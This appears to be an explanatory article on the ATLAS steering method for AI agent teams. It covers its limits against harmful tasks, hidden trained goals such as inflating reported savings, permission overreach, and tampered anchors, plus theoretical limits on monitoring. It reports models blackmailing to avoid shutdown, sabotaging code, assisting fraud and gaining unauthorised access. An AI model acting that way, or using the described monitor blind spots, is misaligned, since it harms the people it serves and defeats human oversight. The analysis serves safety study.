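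A third possibility is that the assignment itself is harmful. For example, the purchasing manager might tell the agent to split a $40,000 order into nine small ones so that nobody has to approve it. ATLAS would build the task anchor from that instruction and steer the agent towards carrying it out, because it has no step that checks whether a task is acceptable. If the agent objected, the correction might weaken the objection, since objecting is a departure from the task. Nobody has tested this, but in the PRISM experiments a different kind of steering turned a model's refusal into a harmful tool call. Models can also go along with harmful work without any steering. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes assisting fraud among its case studies of advanced models acting as agents.

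Finally, the agent might act on a goal it acquired in training. Suppose its developer rewarded it for the savings it reported, and it learned to make savings look large. It buys the right gloves from an approved supplier and stays within its limit, but it calculates the savings using an inflated price for last year. Nearly everything it writes fits its task, its role and the current facts. The anchors contain no direction for inflating savings, and ATLAS does not remove anything outside them.

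High alignment would offer little reassurance in this case, because an agent that conceals what it is doing has to keep track of its official task to be convincing. Strengthening the official task might still outweigh a weak trained goal. Researchers could test this by training a model to have a hidden goal and comparing its behaviour with steering on and off.

Lynch and colleagues also describe models sabotaging code, and in their earlier experiments some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These cases show that models sometimes work against the people they are supposed to serve, but the behaviour alone does not prove that a goal from training caused it.

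### Permissions in the role anchor

ATLAS could still prevent some harmful actions. An agent can do damage without having a bad goal. The glove buyer that starts hiring plumbers, for example, is spending the hospital's money without permission. Role descriptions can state what an agent may and may not do, and ATLAS applies the anchor derived from them to every token, before the agent has finished writing a forbidden request. Pramanik and colleagues argue that written limits define an agent's authority but do not stop its behaviour from drifting towards another agent's role. In the ALARA test, agents exceeded their permissions less often with ATLAS than under ALARA-Scoped.

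The misleading message sent to the Coordinator in the robot tests came closer to an attack, and the agents using ATLAS handled it better than those using A-MEM. But Pramanik and colleagues say the message was easier to handle than a moved object because the Verifier and Monitor caught most of the resulting violations. Some of the resistance therefore came from agents checking one another.

The tests used small teams of agents cooperating on one objective, and none gave an agent a conflicting aim. The ALARA result shows that violations became rarer, but not whether the remaining ones came from confusion, determination to finish a task, or something else.

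The Philadelphia case also differs from the tests in that the model appears to have been working alone on short tasks. Pramanik and colleagues have published no separate result for ATLAS on a single agent. Only Anthropic or another company with access to Claude's hidden states could have used ATLAS there.

### What happens when the anchors are wrong?

ATLAS steers agents towards whatever its anchor texts describe, so mistakes in those texts matter. Pramanik and colleagues tested this on EverMemBench with the twelve-agent team.

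| Anchor texts | Score (%) | Compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1 | +2.0 |
| Reworded | 53.8 | +1.7 |
| Cut to half their length | 52.4 | +0.3 |
| Contradictory | 46.5 | −5.6 |
| Roles swapped between agents | 44.4 | −7.7 |

Imperfect wording did little harm, but wrong content left the team well below its score without steering. Contradictory anchors did about as badly as random directions, which scored 47.8. Agents with swapped roles scored 3.4 points lower than those given random directions, a gap that is probably not due to chance. This suggests that the wrong role misdirected the agents as well as disturbing the model. But EverMemBench only scores answers to questions, so the result doesn't show whether these agents also broke more rules.

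Anyone who can edit the anchor texts can influence the whole team. If someone replaced the glove buyer's role description with that of the manager who approves large orders, the coherence score and alignment could still look excellent, because both would measure agreement with the altered text. An operator would have to protect the anchor texts as carefully as passwords or payment details.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If the testers had used ATLAS, they would presumably have built the state anchor from those instructions, and ATLAS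 would then have reinforced the false statement that the models were in a simulation.

### Can an algorithm certify that an agent keeps its goal?

Li, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) that there are limits to what any automatic check can establish. They use "anchor" to mean a point where information or human judgment enters an autonomous system from outside. ATLAS uses the word differently.

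Their first result concerns an agent's internal record, which includes everything the agent can read, such as its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs. It rests on two assumptions:

- Two possible runs leave exactly the same record, although the agent kept to its goal in one and departed from it in the other.
- The monitor sees only that record.

The monitor must then give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. In the paper's example, a coding agent must update a particular service that it can reach only through an alias. If the alias leads to a different service but every reply looks the same, a monitor cannot detect the error from the record. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. The proof is simple, and its importance depends on whether such pairs of runs can occur in practice, which Li and colleagues say must be established separately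 for each deployment.

Their second result is about predicting whether an agent will ever abandon its goal. Take any computer program and build an agent around it as follows:

1. The agent starts with its assigned goal.
2. While it works, it runs the program in the background, one step at a time.
3. If the program ever finishes, the agent switches to another goal.

This agent keeps its goal forever only if the program never finishes. So an algorithm that could always tell whether an agent will keep its goal could also tell whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

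The theorem concerns a collection of systems that includes these artificial agents, with unlimited memory and time. It shows that no algorithm can certify the goals of every system in the collection if it must always finish and never make a mistake. Some individual agents could still be easy to certify. Li and colleagues say the result also doesn't cover checks over a fixed period, algorithms that may decline to answer, or controllers that change an agent's behaviour.

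ATLAS is a controller of that kind, and its tests stopped at 200 turns, so the theorem leaves open whether ATLAS can work. The theorem rules out a perfect, general guarantee, which Pramanik and colleagues do not offer.

The result about internal records matters more for ATLAS. Suppose the hospital removes a glove supplier from its approved list but the change never reaches the agent. The agent's hidden states are the same as if the supplier were still approved, so reading them can't reveal the problem. A Verifier or Monitor that works from the same record would miss it too.

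The task and role descriptions bring in human instructions from outside, but only when someone writes or revises them. After that, they are part of the record. ATLAS updates the state anchor from the agents' own messages, so the anchor contains new outside information only if an agent has already received it. Checking the hospital's current supplier list before each order would provide the missing outside information.

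Li and colleagues also give a rule for how often to make such checks. If each step has at least a probability p of being correct when all earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least p to the power L. To keep that probability at or above a target τ, the longest stretch between checks is

L* = ln τ ÷ ln p

rounded down. With p = 0.95 and a target of 50%, L* is 13 steps.

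The ALARA violation rates, 9.3% of turns with ALARA-Scoped and 6.8% with ATLAS, are a rough guide to p, although Li and colleagues do not apply their rule to ATLAS. For an even chance of no violation between checks, an operator would need to check every 7 turns with ALARA-Scoped and every 9 with ATLAS. For a 90% chance, the operator would need to check after every turn with either system. The improvement from ATLAS is useful, but it hardly reduces the need for oversight.

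People are also imperfect checkers. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

### The safeguards that Pramanik and colleagues recommend

Pramanik and colleagues write that ATLAS does not guarantee safety or factual correctness and does not replace fact-checking or other safety controls, a more modest claim than the one in the headline of the university's release. For high-stakes work, they recommend access controls, logging, human oversight and external safety checks.

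Pramanik and colleagues also warn that better coordination can make teams of agents more capable, which would include teams doing harmful work. A team carrying out a fraud, for example, would benefit from remembering its plan, keeping to assigned roles and using the latest information. The researchers urge users to assess the risk of misuse, especially when agents can call tools or change a shared memory.

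The ATLAS test system logged each agent's role, the facts it retrieved, the changes it proposed, its tool calls and any drift alerts. A similar log at the hospital would show nine glove orders placed for the same manager on one day. Software that restricts the agent to its own account would stop it from using the nurse's password, and an auditor with last year's invoices could find the inflated savings.
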